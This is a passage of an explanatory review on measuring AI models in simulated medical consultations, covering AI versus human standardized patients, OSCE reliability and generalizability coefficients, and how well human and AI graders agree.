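Because MedSP1000 does not use the levels, its scores don't reflect how advanced each item is. In the stroke case, the communication items include introducing yourself and obtaining informed consent for a dangerous drug. Obtaining consent is much harder, but the two items count equally. A model could earn 50% by completing all the easy items or a mix of easy and hard ones, and a committee would probably put the two performances at different levels.

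MedPI's four-point scale is slightly closer to the Milestones because it describes better and worse conduct. But MedPI grades one conversation at a time, whereas a resident at Level 3 for history taking must consistently take comprehensive histories. The four points also do not represent stages of training.

No published study appears to have placed an AI system on the Milestones levels. Doing so would require linking each rubric item to a subcompetency and a level, then deciding how often a model must succeed for its performance to count as consistent. This would be easier than with a resident in one respect, because a computer can run hundreds of suitable cases. A model with uneven skills would be harder to place, since it might not fit any single level.

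### Can an AI patient stand in for a person?

All of these scores depend on the AI patient. History taking becomes too easy if the patient reveals everything at once and impossible if it forgets the script. In *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe AI patients' behavior as unstable. To address this, they use one part of the system to select the facts that the doctor's question justifies revealing and another to put them into words.

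The best direct comparison of AI and human standardized patients comes from a November 2026 trial by Yanagita (2026) at a Japanese university hospital. Forty-eight medical students each interviewed a human standardized patient and an AI patient, who both played the same two cases, depression and appendicitis. Half the students started with the human, and the two sessions were at least three days apart. Two specialists scored every interview on selected items from a standard form for observing trainees.

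The students averaged 23.9 points with the human patient and 22.7 with the AI. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it came mainly from history taking and overall clinical competence. The students were about equally satisfied with both patients and reported similar rapport, but they felt more actively engaged in taking the history with the AI.

But the interviews also differed in format, because students typed to the AI patient, which ran on the old GPT-4o model, and spoke face to face with the human one. Yanagita suggests that typing and the lack of facial expressions and gestures may explain the lower scores. Google's video pilot supports this, since doctors there scored much higher when they could speak. The specialists must also have known which patient was the AI, because one kind of interview produced a video and the other a chat log. A third group of students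 typing to a human patient would have helped separate the effect of typing from that of the AI.

The trial shows that a score from a text conversation with an AI patient is not interchangeable with a score from an in-person encounter with a human one. This matters when comparing a model's automated score with a student's OSCE result. It matters less for ranking models, because the order would stay the same if the AI patient lowered every model's score by the same amount. But some models may elicit more information from an AI patient than others, and the students' results cannot establish whether they do.

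Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, compared the replies of AI patients with those of human actors. They gave ten language models the doctors' questions from 21 recorded interviews in which actors played patients with breathing problems. The actors used about 13 words per reply. Two models were close to this, but several used between 36 and 41, and one averaged almost 90. Every model's replies also contained fewer hesitations than the actors' and stayed closer to the wording and subject of the doctor's last question.

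Long, tidy answers could make a consultation easier, because a talkative patient may mention a symptom before the doctor thinks to ask. In an example conversation from MedPI, the patient begins by explaining that her seizures have become more frequent, especially mid-morning, and that she would like to discuss neurostimulation devices, dietary therapies and surgery. Some real patients are this well prepared, but with many others the doctor would have to work much harder to learn the same information.

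Still, the comparison does not prove that AI patients give away too much, because Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues measured how closely the replies resembled the actors', not how many facts each reply revealed. Some of the hesitations are also missing because writing differs from speech. Instructions can also change an AI patient's manner. Fajardo and colleagues gave their AI patients memories and changing emotions, and report that some resisted intrusive questions from a doctor who had not built trust.

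AI patients are probably least suitable for testing bedside manner. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) notes that evaluations of AI patients repeatedly find an "empathy gap," in which the dialogue is fluent but the relationship feels wrong to learners. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) adds that a good checklist score with an AI patient cannot establish whether a real patient would feel understood or reassured. An AI grader can check whether the doctor acknowledged a patient's fear, but it can't learn from the AI patient whether this helped, because the AI patient wasn't actually afraid.

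For now, a sensible compromise is to use AI patients while building a system and people playing patients for the final test, as Nagda and colleagues did with AMIE. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a similar approach for a system that interviews psychiatric patients. After training the system in simulation, the researchers had clinicians play the patients in 60 OSCE scenarios, without telling them whether they were typing to the trained system or the original model. This gave the clinicians a chance to notice any habits the system had learned that worked only on simulated patients.

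## How many cases, patients and repeat runs does a reliable score need?

A test with human actors can cover perhaps a hundred cases, and an automated one more than a thousand. How much the extra cases help depends on what makes scores unreliable. Medical educators have studied this in OSCEs for decades, and their methods also work for AI.

### One case is a poor guide to the next

Performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on another, which educators call *case specificity*. This is partly because students know more about some problems than others, or have met more patients with them. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the scores of 111 South Korean students who saw the same eight cases on July 12, 2021. The spread of those scores suggests that results on any two cases correlated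 at only about 0.3 on average. A student's score on one case would therefore account for less than a tenth of the variation in scores on another.

*A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) pooled 188 alpha reliability coefficients from 39 studies. Alpha measures how consistently the parts of an exam rank the same candidates, and it normally runs from 0 to 1. The average alpha was 0.66 across stations and 0.78 across items within a station.

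The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks because all the items at a station share one patient, one examiner and the same few minutes. A student who happens to know about headaches will collect most of the marks at a headache station, so a school that checked only whether the items within each station agreed would overestimate how reliably the exam measured its students' ability.

Communication scores were less reliable than clinical skill scores across stations but more reliable within them. The result across stations is surprising, since a good manner ought to carry over from one patient to the next more easily than knowledge of a particular disease. Perhaps calming an angry relative and explaining a new medicine are more different than they seem. Within a station, examiners may form one impression of a student and mark all the communication items to match, which would make the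 items agree without making them more accurate.

Whether a reliability of 0.66 is good enough depends on what the score will be used to decide. Park and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that reliability should be at least 0.90 for certification, 0.80 to 0.89 for exams at the end of a course, and 0.70 to 0.79 when less is at stake. Under the standard formula for lengthening a test, an exam at 0.66 would need about twice as many stations to reach 0.80 and between four and five times as many to reach 0.90, assuming the new stations are as good as the old ones.

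### Splitting up the variation

Alpha combines everything that makes a score unreliable. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach developed, separates the sources. A *facet* is any source of variation other than the candidate, such as the case or the checklist item. Once researchers know how much each facet contributes, they can calculate how reliable the score would be if the exam had more cases or checklist items.

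In the Korean exam, each of the eight cases had about 20 items. The table shows the sources of variation in marks for single items.

| Source | Share of variation | What it means | Divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1.45% | Some students are better overall | – |
| Case | 2.03% | Some cases are harder for everyone | 8 cases |
| Item within a case | 51.34% | Some items are harder for everyone | 160 items |
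| Student by case | 2.60% | Some students do better on particular cases | 8 cases |
| Residual | 42.58% | Some students do better on particular items, plus chance | 160 items |

The student's share is small, but it is a share of the variation in a single checklist tick, from which an examiner can learn almost nothing about a student. Over a whole exam, a student's luck with particular cases and items partly evens out, so each source of error shrinks in proportion to the number of cases or items. The student's ability stays the same throughout, so its share of the variation grows.

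The *G coefficient* is the share of variation in total scores that reflects real differences between students, when the aim is to rank them. A hard case does not affect the ranking if everyone faces it, so the formula leaves out the case and item rows and counts only the two rows in which students differ from one another:

G = 1.45 / (1.45 + 2.60/8 + 42.58/160) = 1.45 / (1.45 + 0.325 + 0.266) = 0.71

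The *Phi coefficient* is the same share when the aim is to judge students against a fixed standard. Now difficulty matters too, because a student who gets hard cases may fall below a mark that she would have reached with easier ones. The formula therefore adds the other two rows:

Phi = 1.45 / (1.45 + 0.325 + 0.266 + 2.03/8 + 51.34/160) = 1.45 / 2.616 = 0.55

The published figure is 0.56, and the difference is probably due to rounding. Case difficulty also matters. The exam used a different set of cases on each of its four days, and the average score was 67% on July 12 and 70% on July 14, so a fixed pass mark would probably have treated the July 12 group more harshly. Methods such as borderline regression reduce this problem by setting a separate pass mark for each station.

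### More cases or more items?

Park and colleagues' figures suggest that schools would improve an exam's reliability more by adding cases than by adding items to each case. They recommend the opposite, reasoning that most of the variation came from items within cases, while the cases themselves accounted for 2% at most.

| Design | Total items | G |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cases of 20 items | 160 | 0.71 |
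| 8 cases of 40 items | 320 | 0.76 |
| 16 cases of 20 items | 320 | 0.83 |
| 8 cases with unlimited items | Unlimited | 0.82 |

Doubling the number of cases raises G more than doubling the number of items, and even more than asking an infinite number of questions about the same eight patients. The large item share, 51.34%, measures how much items differ in difficulty, which has no effect on G. The small case share likewise measures how much cases differ in difficulty. Case specificity appears separately in the student-by-case row, where its 2.60% share is nearly twice the student's own. Only adding cases can reduce the error it causes.

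The advice still makes some practical sense. Going from eight cases to ten would have required 32 more examiners and eight more standardized patients, while a longer checklist requires few extra resources. On July 14, when G was 0.69, one more item per case would have raised it to the target of 0.70. But Park and colleagues also warn against padding the checklist. Their vaccination case had plenty of important questions to ask, while a case about a woman whose partner had bruised her eye may have had fewer.

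The number of stations needed also varies between exams. In *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors*, Möltner, Lehmann and colleagues (2020) got a G coefficient of 0.65 from four stations in Heidelberg, each with five minutes for the task and three for feedback. They calculate that ten stations would give 0.82. The Korean exam would reach only 0.75 with ten cases. Brannick and colleagues also found that some OSCEs are more reliable than others for reasons nobody fully understands, so a school cannot simply copy another school's number of stations.

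It also cannot always trust another school's coefficient. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report a G of 0.93 for the 18-station final exam at Mexico's national university. Their table of results gives a variance of 17.652 for students and 187.374 for the residual, which includes the student-by-station differences. The standard formula then gives:

G = 17.652 / (17.652 + 187.374/18) = 0.63

With those variances, the exam would have needed about 141 stations to reach 0.93. The lower figure, 0.63, is also more plausible because the earlier final exams that Trejo-Mejía and colleagues cite had coefficients between 0.51 and 0.78. A coefficient of 0.93 would be high enough for certification by the usual rule of thumb, while 0.63 would be too low even for a practice exam.

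### Repeated Milestones ratings

Under the Milestones, committees rate each resident every six months instead of scoring stations, so researchers can check whether the ratings form a consistent pattern. *Longitudinal Reliability of Milestones-Based Learning Trajectories in Family Medicine Residents* (Park, Hamstra and colleagues, 2021) followed 3,872 residents in 514 programs through six rounds of ratings over three years.

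*Growth-rate reliability*, which measures how well the ratings separate residents who improve quickly from those who improve slowly, averaged 0.63. *Growth-curve reliability*, which suits research that statistically models the whole course of residents' progress, averaged 0.91. The 0.63 is the relevant figure for a program director who wants to know whether one resident is improving faster than another.

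Even that may be an overestimate, because committees can look up a resident's last rating, and their expectations may account for some of the consistency. In the first round of ratings, differences between programs accounted for about 35% of the variation, compared with 17% to 26% for differences between residents. Some programs may attract better residents, and some committees may be stricter. The ratings cannot separate these explanations, because only one committee rates each resident.

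### What varies when the candidate is a model?

The same arithmetic works when the candidates are AI models. The facets are then the case, the patient, the grader, the prompt (the written instructions given to the model) and the run (one attempt at a case). Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may conduct the same consultation differently on a second run.

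A model can also repeat a case with no memory of its first attempt, which a student cannot do. Researchers can therefore separate a model's luck on one attempt from its strengths and weaknesses on that case. A human OSCE score usually combines the two.

The largest automated test and the latest trial with actors sampled these facets very differently.

| Facet | MedSP1000 | AMIE video trial |
|---|---|---|
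| Cases | 1,638 | 100 |
| Patients | One AI model | 15 actors |
| Graders | One AI model | 20 physicians |
| Runs per case | One | One |
| Doctors for comparison | None | 10 |

MedSP1000 has enough cases to measure a model's score precisely. Liang and colleagues report a score of 60.4% for GPT-5.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 58.7% to 62.3%, or a little under two points either way. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so a test with 100 similar cases would have a margin of about seven points. The true margin for MedSP1000 is probably somewhat wider than published, because its cases come from only 613 articles, and cases from the same article may resemble one another.

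But Liang and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling only the cases, so it indicates how much the score might change with other cases, not how much it might change if a different model played the patient or did the grading.

Suppose, as an invented example, that real differences between models account for 4% of the variation in scores on single cases. Another 30% comes from how particular models do on particular cases, 1% from how they do with particular AI patients, and 1% from how they do with particular graders. The remaining 64% comes from everything else, including chance differences between runs.

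| Source of error | 1,638 cases, one AI patient, one grader | 100 cases, three AI patients, three graders |
|---|---|---|
| Model by case | 30/1,638 = 0.02 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| Model by AI patient | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Model by grader | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Everything else | 64/1,638 = 0.04 | 64/300 = 0.21 |
| **Total error** | **2.06** | **1.18** |
| **G** | **4/6.06 = 0.66** | **4/5.18 = 0.77** |

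The second design ranks the models more reliably than the first, with 300 consultations per model instead of 1,638. The first design almost eliminates the error from cases but does not reduce the error from using only one patient and one grader. If those two sources of error were zero instead of 1%, the first design would be better. No published study appears to have measured these errors for complete medical consultations.

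### More cases cannot replace a second grader

Outside medicine, researchers have begun to measure how much the grader affects a score's reliability. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analyzed 350,000 grades that nine AI graders gave to chatbots' answers to general questions. Most of the chatbots were 42 systems, made by configuring the prompt of each of 14 models in three ways. Anand shows that with one grader, reliability approaches a ceiling as the number of questions grows. In the invented example, the ceiling with one grader and one AI patient is 4/(4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67.

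The ceiling depends on the graders. When Anand included all nine graders, one of them old and another deliberately weak, it was between 0.60 and 0.79 across four sets of questions. With only the six current graders, it rose to between 0.80 and 0.93. A single good grader can therefore be enough to rank a wide range of models.

Ranking the best models is harder. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of variation due to differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets. MedSP1000 would have the same problem. Its scores run from 39.5% to 60.4%, and a different grader would be unlikely to put MedGemma ahead of GPT-5.5, but could much more easily reverse the order of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are three points apart.

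Better scoring instructions can improve reliability as much as extra graders. On one set of questions, replacing a generic 0-to-5 scale with the test's own instructions, its 1-to-10 scale and some reference answers cut the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.80 from 18 to three. MedSP1000's rubric items are even more specific, covering particular actions such as giving 10 mg of a drug. Its graders may well disagree less than Anand's did, so the ceiling would be higher.

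How much graders differ also depends on what they score. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same call transcripts on a range of qualities. On average, differences between the calls accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in a score, but for sentiment they accounted for 74%. If medical graders behave similarly, one grader might be enough to judge whether a model asked about allergies but not whether it showed empathy.

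Ignoring the grader's errors becomes more misleading as a test gets bigger. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew. If the grader is slightly biased, more data narrows the interval around the wrong number.

The published interval for GPT-5.5 is still roughly right if the AI patient and the AI grader are fixed parts of the test. Möltner and colleagues call a facet *fixed* when only the actual stations or examiners are of interest, and *random* when they stand for a wider group. With both facets fixed, the interval describes how well GPT-5.5 does with one particular AI patient, as scored by one particular AI grader, which is not what most readers want to know.

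### Does it matter which AI plays the patient?

The little evidence available suggests that the choice of model to play the patient has little effect on the score. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o played the doctor in 100 cases while three different models took turns as the patient. GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points.

Changing the AI patient hardly changed one doctor's score. But with only one doctor, the test could not show whether some models do better than others with a particular patient, which would change their ranking. A patient that lowers every model's score by 10 points leaves the ranking the same, while one that gives the right answers only to questions in a certain style could change it a lot.

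A better test needs several doctors as well as several patients. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, ran such a test with eight models on 50 of their 333 cases. They tried four AI patients, and four graders for the history-taking part of the score. They describe the rankings as relatively stable, which is encouraging, though 50 cases are too few to settle the order of models with similar scores.

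### How many runs?

In the main KlinikeBench results, each model attempted each case once. To pass a case, it had to diagnose the patient correctly, ask about every required topic and take every required action. Claude Opus 5 came first, passing 29.4% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 28.8%. The difference is two cases out of 333, so a second run could easily reverse the order.

Chance may also explain some of the results from smaller experiments. When Fang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra more and more steps to complete a consultation, its pass rate on 50 cases went from 28% to 34%, then 32%, then 36%. Each case is worth two percentage points, so these changes amount to a net difference of only one to three cases. More steps probably help, but one run of 50 cases cannot show how much.

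Repeating a whole test is the simplest way to find out how much chance affects the scores, and the effect varies by model and test. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measures how well models support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. In three identical rounds, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7% on the main measure, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed between 12.3% and 13.5%. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models kept the same order throughout, but the gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 shrank from 2.7 points to 0.5 in the second round. *LiveClin* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, reports minimal variation over three runs.

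Liang and colleagues tried to remove the randomness by setting every model's *temperature* to 0, which makes the model choose the most likely next word each time. This makes a test easier to reproduce, but it does not show how the model would perform at the settings people normally use. It also does not deal with the other facets. For example, a slightly different prompt could still produce a different consultation.

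Consistent repeats can also give false confidence. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated grades for 120 pieces of student writing. When the same AI grader marked everything again with the same prompt, the typical agreement was 0.93. But the G coefficient for a single grade was only 0.74 after accounting for differences between graders and prompts. Marking everything five times raised it to 0.78, while four marks from two graders with two prompts each raised it to 0.88. Because the grades are simulated, the exact numbers are only illustrative, but the arithmetic is the same as for the Korean exam.

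Researchers should also check that the model grades the work again on each repeat run. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated grades were at first exact copies of earlier ones, because the service that passed requests to the models had stored the earlier replies and sent them back. If this had been missed, the AI graders would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

Adding a new case usually improves an estimate of a model's average score more than rerunning an old one, because it reduces the effect of chance in both the choice of cases and the runs. Repeat runs are more useful for learning what kind of mistakes a model makes. A model that diagnoses 80% of cases correctly might get the same 20% wrong every time, or it might get any case wrong one time in five. A hospital could avoid using the first kind of model for the conditions it misses, but the second kind could misdiagnose any patient.

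### A hundred cases but only ten doctors

Comparisons with doctors add another facet, because the doctors in a trial are a sample of doctors in general. In the AMIE video trial, Nagda and colleagues compared AMIE's score with a doctor's for each of the 100 cases. AMIE scored 83% on the overall checklist and the doctors scored 68%. They calculated that if there were really no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a billion.

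That calculation treats the 100 cases as separate pieces of evidence, but only ten doctors saw them, about ten cases each. A doctor who habitually forgets to ask about medicines may lose that point in case after case, and the calculation counts that one habit each time. The result is strong evidence that AMIE would beat the same ten doctors on similar cases, but weaker evidence that it would beat other doctors.

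How much weaker depends on how much doctors differ, which the Warsaw trial suggests could be a lot. The commercial system's lead in diagnosis varied widely from doctor to doctor in that trial, though part of this may be because the doctors saw different cases. Suppose the true scores of doctors like those in the AMIE trial typically differ from their average by 10 points. The average of ten doctors would then have a standard error of about 10/√10 = 3.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly six or seven points either way, however many cases they saw. AMIE's overall lead of 15 points is well outside that margin, but its eight-point lead in history taking might not be once the uncertainty from the cases is added.

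Using more doctors with fewer cases each would have made the comparison more precise without adding any consultations. With 50 doctors and two cases each, the same assumption gives an uncertainty of 1.4 points instead of 3.2. But the researchers would have had to recruit and train five times as many doctors, which is probably the main reason trials like this use so few.

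## How far do graders agree, and can an AI do the grading?

The more graders disagree, the more graders an exam needs. Researchers measure disagreement in several ways, and the simplest can make careless grading look good.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two examiners watch the same 100 students interview Mr. Hall. Each examiner records whether the student asks where the pain is, and almost all the students do.

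| | Examiner B: yes | Examiner B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Examiner A: yes** | 91 | 4 |
| **Examiner A: no** | 4 | 1 |

The examiners agree about 92 students, so their *percentage agreement* is 92%. But each of them ticked "yes" 95 times, and two people who did that at random, without watching anybody, would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It runs up to 1 for perfect agreement, and 0 means that the examiners did no better than chance:

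kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

The low kappa is fair because the examiners, between them, marked nine students as having forgotten the question but agreed on only one. On a harder item that half the students pass, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between students. It applies the idea behind the G and Phi coefficients to graders. *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, by Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, uses the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and above 0.9 is excellent.

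The usual form of the ICC is stricter than an ordinary correlation. If one examiner gives five students 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.56. With a pass mark of 4, the first examiner would pass two students and the second would pass four. Both kappa and the ICC also fall when the students perform very similarly, because small disagreements then make up most of the variation.

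### One resident, many ratings

Schott, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *Direct Observation Assessment of Milestones*, tested whether supervisors who watch the same performance agree about a resident. They built an observation form from the ACGME's emergency medicine milestones, with almost unchanged wording. Faculty then watched videos of three residents, at different stages of training, treating a patient with a tear in the aorta.

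On one version of the form, the faculty assigned milestone levels for nine subcompetencies. The ICC was near zero for eight of them and 0.13 for the ninth. On every item, each resident got a 1 or 2 from at least one rater and a 3 or higher from another. The other version was a 19-item checklist, and most of its kappas were also near zero, so putting the milestones into a checklist did not make up for their broad wording. Adjusting for how strict each rater was barely changed the results, so differences in strictness were not the problem.

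The raters' only training was a 10-minute video that introduced the form without explaining how to apply it. The three residents' average ratings were also within a point of each other, which tends to lower an ICC. But this similarity cannot explain why raters who watched the same video gave such different ratings.

This result casts doubt on forms completed by a single supervisor, and Schott and colleagues warn that many programs had already adopted similar ones. It is less damaging to the Milestones themselves, because a Clinical Competency Committee combines months of reports from many people. Combining reports can average out errors that vary from one report to the next, but not errors that all the supervisors share.

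### One overall impression

One such mistake is the *halo effect*, in which a rater's general opinion of a resident influences every separate rating. In *Challenges in measuring ACGME competencies*, Natesan, Batley and colleagues (2018) looked for it with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds how few underlying qualities could account for a larger set of ratings. They used 531 evaluations of emergency medicine residents and 93 of neurology residents at a hospital in Beirut. Each evaluation had one rating for each of the six core competencies, without the finer divisions of the Milestones.

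In Natesan and colleagues' data, the six emergency medicine ratings had an alpha of 0.93, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two ratings, so one would account for about half the variation in another. They conclude that any one rating could replace the other five, and that supervisors mostly record a gut feeling. That seems too strong, because this much overlap still leaves room for supervisors to notice that a resident knows her medicine but is rude to nurses. Some of the overlap also presumably reflects real ability, because a hard-working resident tends to improve at several things at once.

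Identical ratings are harder to excuse, because few residents are equally good at everything on a form. At one US anesthesiology program, *Analysis of Milestone-based End-of-rotation Evaluations for Ten Residents* found that, on average, 51% of evaluations gave a resident the same score for every subcompetency on the form. The forms covered 18 subcompetencies on average. In Beirut, where the forms had only six ratings, 6.65% were identical throughout. The anesthesiology figure comes from only ten residents. On three rotations nobody gave identical scores, so the habit seems to depend heavily on the department. Longer forms may also encourage it, since a busy supervisor has more boxes to fill in.

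The halo effect harms a resident mainly by making her feedback less useful. If her communication score only reflects her supervisors' general opinion of her, she can't learn from it whether she needs to work on communication.

### Racial and ethnic differences

A prejudiced general impression can also bias every rating. In the national study of 9,026 internal medicine residents, Boatright and colleagues compared residents' scores on the sum of 22 ratings, adjusting for age, sex and scores on a licensing exam. In the second year, residents from groups underrepresented in medicine, such as Black and Hispanic residents, scored 2.5 points below White residents, and Asian residents scored 1.9 points below White residents. Both gaps disappeared by the end of the third year.

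That gap is only about a tenth of a point per rating on a nine-point scale, but it can matter near a threshold. Six months before the end of training, the odds that a committee rated an Asian resident ready for unsupervised practice were 22% lower than for a White resident. Second-year ratings can also affect who gets into a competitive subspecialty.

The study could not compare the ratings with how well the residents treated patients, so it cannot prove that the raters were biased. Bias is a plausible explanation, especially because the gap between White and underrepresented residents was absent from the adjusted ratings at the first assessment and appeared later. Unequal teaching or opportunities during residency, which would also be unfair, could produce the same pattern.

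The Milestones may still be better than the system they replaced. HealthDay's *Milestone Rating System Improved Residency Knowledge Ratings Bias* (2023) describes a study by Bradley Gray and colleagues of 59,835 internal medicine residents who trained before or after the change.

| Group | Bias in knowledge ratings before the Milestones | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black or Latino residents | −0.40 standard deviations | Smaller than −0.15, except for US-born Black residents (−0.26) |
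| Asian residents born in the US | −0.24 | Smaller than −0.15 |
| Asian residents born elsewhere | −0.36 | Smaller than −0.15 |

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but a gradual change in attitudes is a less convincing explanation because the ratings departed from their earlier trend at about the time the Milestones were introduced. Written descriptions of each level probably leave less room for prejudice than bare numbers do. The two studies are compatible, since a bias can shrink considerably without disappearing.

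### AI graders of students and residents

Human grading is therefore not a very high standard for an AI grader, and it is an awkward one because most studies score the AI by how well it agrees with people.

The best-known success in AI grading covers a single exam item. In *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment*, Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues (2024) used language models to judge whether each student had summarized the patient's medical history, based on transcripts of 2,027 recorded OSCE consultations at a Texas medical school. On the 2022 exams, GPT-4's grades agreed with the human graders' at a kappa of 0.88.

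On the same task, however, GPT-4's kappa was only 0.42 for the 2019 exams and 0.56 for the 2020 exams. The other leading models' kappas also jumped in 2021, so the cause was probably a change in the human marking, as Shakur and colleagues suggest. The 2019 kappa may be low partly because 89% of students got full credit that year, and kappa tends to be lower when most scores are the same. But about 70% got full credit in both 2020 and 2021, so this effect doesn't explain why GPT-4's kappa rose from 0.56 to 0.87. We can't tell from a low kappa alone whether the AI or the examiners were wrong.

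AI graders did less well on broader tests. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on ten recorded interviews, using a 28-item scale that covers most of what a good interviewer does, from opening the conversation to agreeing on a plan. The models scored each item that applied from 1 to 5. Depending on the model and the instructions, they matched the experts' score exactly 27% to 44% of the time on average, and came within one point 67% to 87% of the time. The second range is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that gave every item a 4 without reading anything would be within one point whenever the experts chose 3, 4 or 5.

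In Yokose and colleagues' 2025 study, ChatGPT-4 and physicians scored 11 Japanese students who had interviewed a patient with abdominal pain. Agreement between them (ICC) was 0.36 for history taking and close to zero for the other five skills. ChatGPT-4 gave higher scores, with a median total of 30 out of 36 compared with the physicians' 24. Half of its totals fell between 29 and 31, so its scores barely distinguished one student from another. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the physicians watched videos while ChatGPT-4 read transcripts, and 11 students with one case are too few to support firm conclusions.

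Partin, Dambro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Agreement Between ChatGPT and the Clinical Competency Committee*, compared the Milestones levels that ChatGPT and the committee assigned to 24 family medicine residents. They gave ChatGPT the text of the milestones and the comments supervisors had written about the residents over six months. The two sets of levels correlated strongly for almost every subcompetency but differed by 0.58 on average.

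The correlation is strong partly because the sample mixed first-, second- and third-year residents. Comments about third-years usually describe more advanced work, so a grader can get the broad order right just by detecting seniority. Among first-years alone, most correlations were weak to moderate, and the correlation for medical knowledge was 0.02. ChatGPT generally rated first-years at least one level higher than the committee did, but it rated third-years slightly lower on patient care and medical knowledge. ChatGPT may not have accounted for how inexperienced the first-years were, or the committee, which knew each resident's year, may have expected too little of first-years and too much of third-years.

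These studies all used models that are now obsolete. A newer model, GPT-5.4, did much better in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), which compared its ratings of communication skills with those from five human sources. The study compared each of the six sources with the others, and GPT-5.4 had the second-highest ICC (0.746), so replacing one of these human raters with the model would probably not have made the scores worse. In *CaseMaster* (2026), AI scores for students' spoken case presentations had an ICC of 0.88 with the average expert score, but there were only eight presentations.

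AI graders' agreement with experts still varies widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated AI and expert scores and found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Correlations also don't measure how generous a grader is. If every student in Japan had received ChatGPT-4's extra six points, the correlation would not have fallen.

### What an AI grades well

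An AI grader does best when everything it needs is in the transcript. Geathers and colleagues gave an older Gemini model the videos and had it score pacing and non-verbal skills. The model disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict, perhaps partly because the camera often showed only one speaker. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human evaluators' scores for 67 dialogues. The ICC was 0.41 across all stations but 0.85 for those where the student only had to talk to the patient, not interpret a document.

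It also helps if each item covers only one thing. Huang, Bourgeade and Illina (2026), in *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs*, found that models misjudged items such as asking about memory or concentration problems. Some treated the "or" as an "and" and failed a doctor who had asked about only one of them. When the researchers split such items into parts and used ordinary software to combine the answers, one Qwen model's accuracy rose from 84% to 90.5% on dialogues with deliberate mistakes. Splitting did not help on dialogues where the doctor did nearly everything right. These accuracies are slightly uncertain because the dialogues were synthetic and GPT-4o produced the answer key, which the researchers then corrected.

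Graders also have to decide how strict to be. Suppose a doctor asks "Do you smoke?" and the patient replies that he smokes ten cigarettes a day. A strict grader could reasonably withhold the point because the doctor never asked how much he smokes, and a lenient one could reasonably give it because the information came out. When Huang and colleagues ran the same instructions twice, the two sets of marks agreed with a kappa of about 0.9. When they changed only the wording, from strict to relaxed, kappa fell to 0.66. If a test doesn't specify how strict to be, an AI grader's marks can therefore be very repeatable and still depend on a single word in its instructions.

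Geathers and colleagues found that models did better on concrete behavior than on items that needed subtle judgement. This is probably true in general, but there are exceptions. In the comparison with GPT-5.4, models generally matched people better on empathy than on how explicit the clinician was. On some subtle qualities, human raters agree too little to give an AI grader a stable standard to match. The French study also had people rate dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and the ICC between the human raters was 0.13 at best.

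### AI graders of AI

The direct evidence that AI graders match physicians' judgement of other AI systems is thinner than the popularity of automated tests would suggest.

OpenAI's HealthBench includes a set of examples for checking a grader's decisions against physicians'. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) report in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that all five models they used as reference graders scored above 0.6 on these examples. They consider this solid, but a grader with such a score can still make many mistakes on individual items.

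For MedSP1000, the share of clinicians' ratings that were 4 or 5 combines ratings of six aspects of the simulation, and only one of those aspects was whether the AI grader was right. Liang and colleagues also report that pairs of clinicians gave exactly the same rating 83.3% of the time. As with the two examiners and Mr. Hall, this agreement is less reassuring when nearly all the ratings are high. If 85% of the ratings were 5s and the rest 4s, for example, the clinicians would agree 74.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.35.

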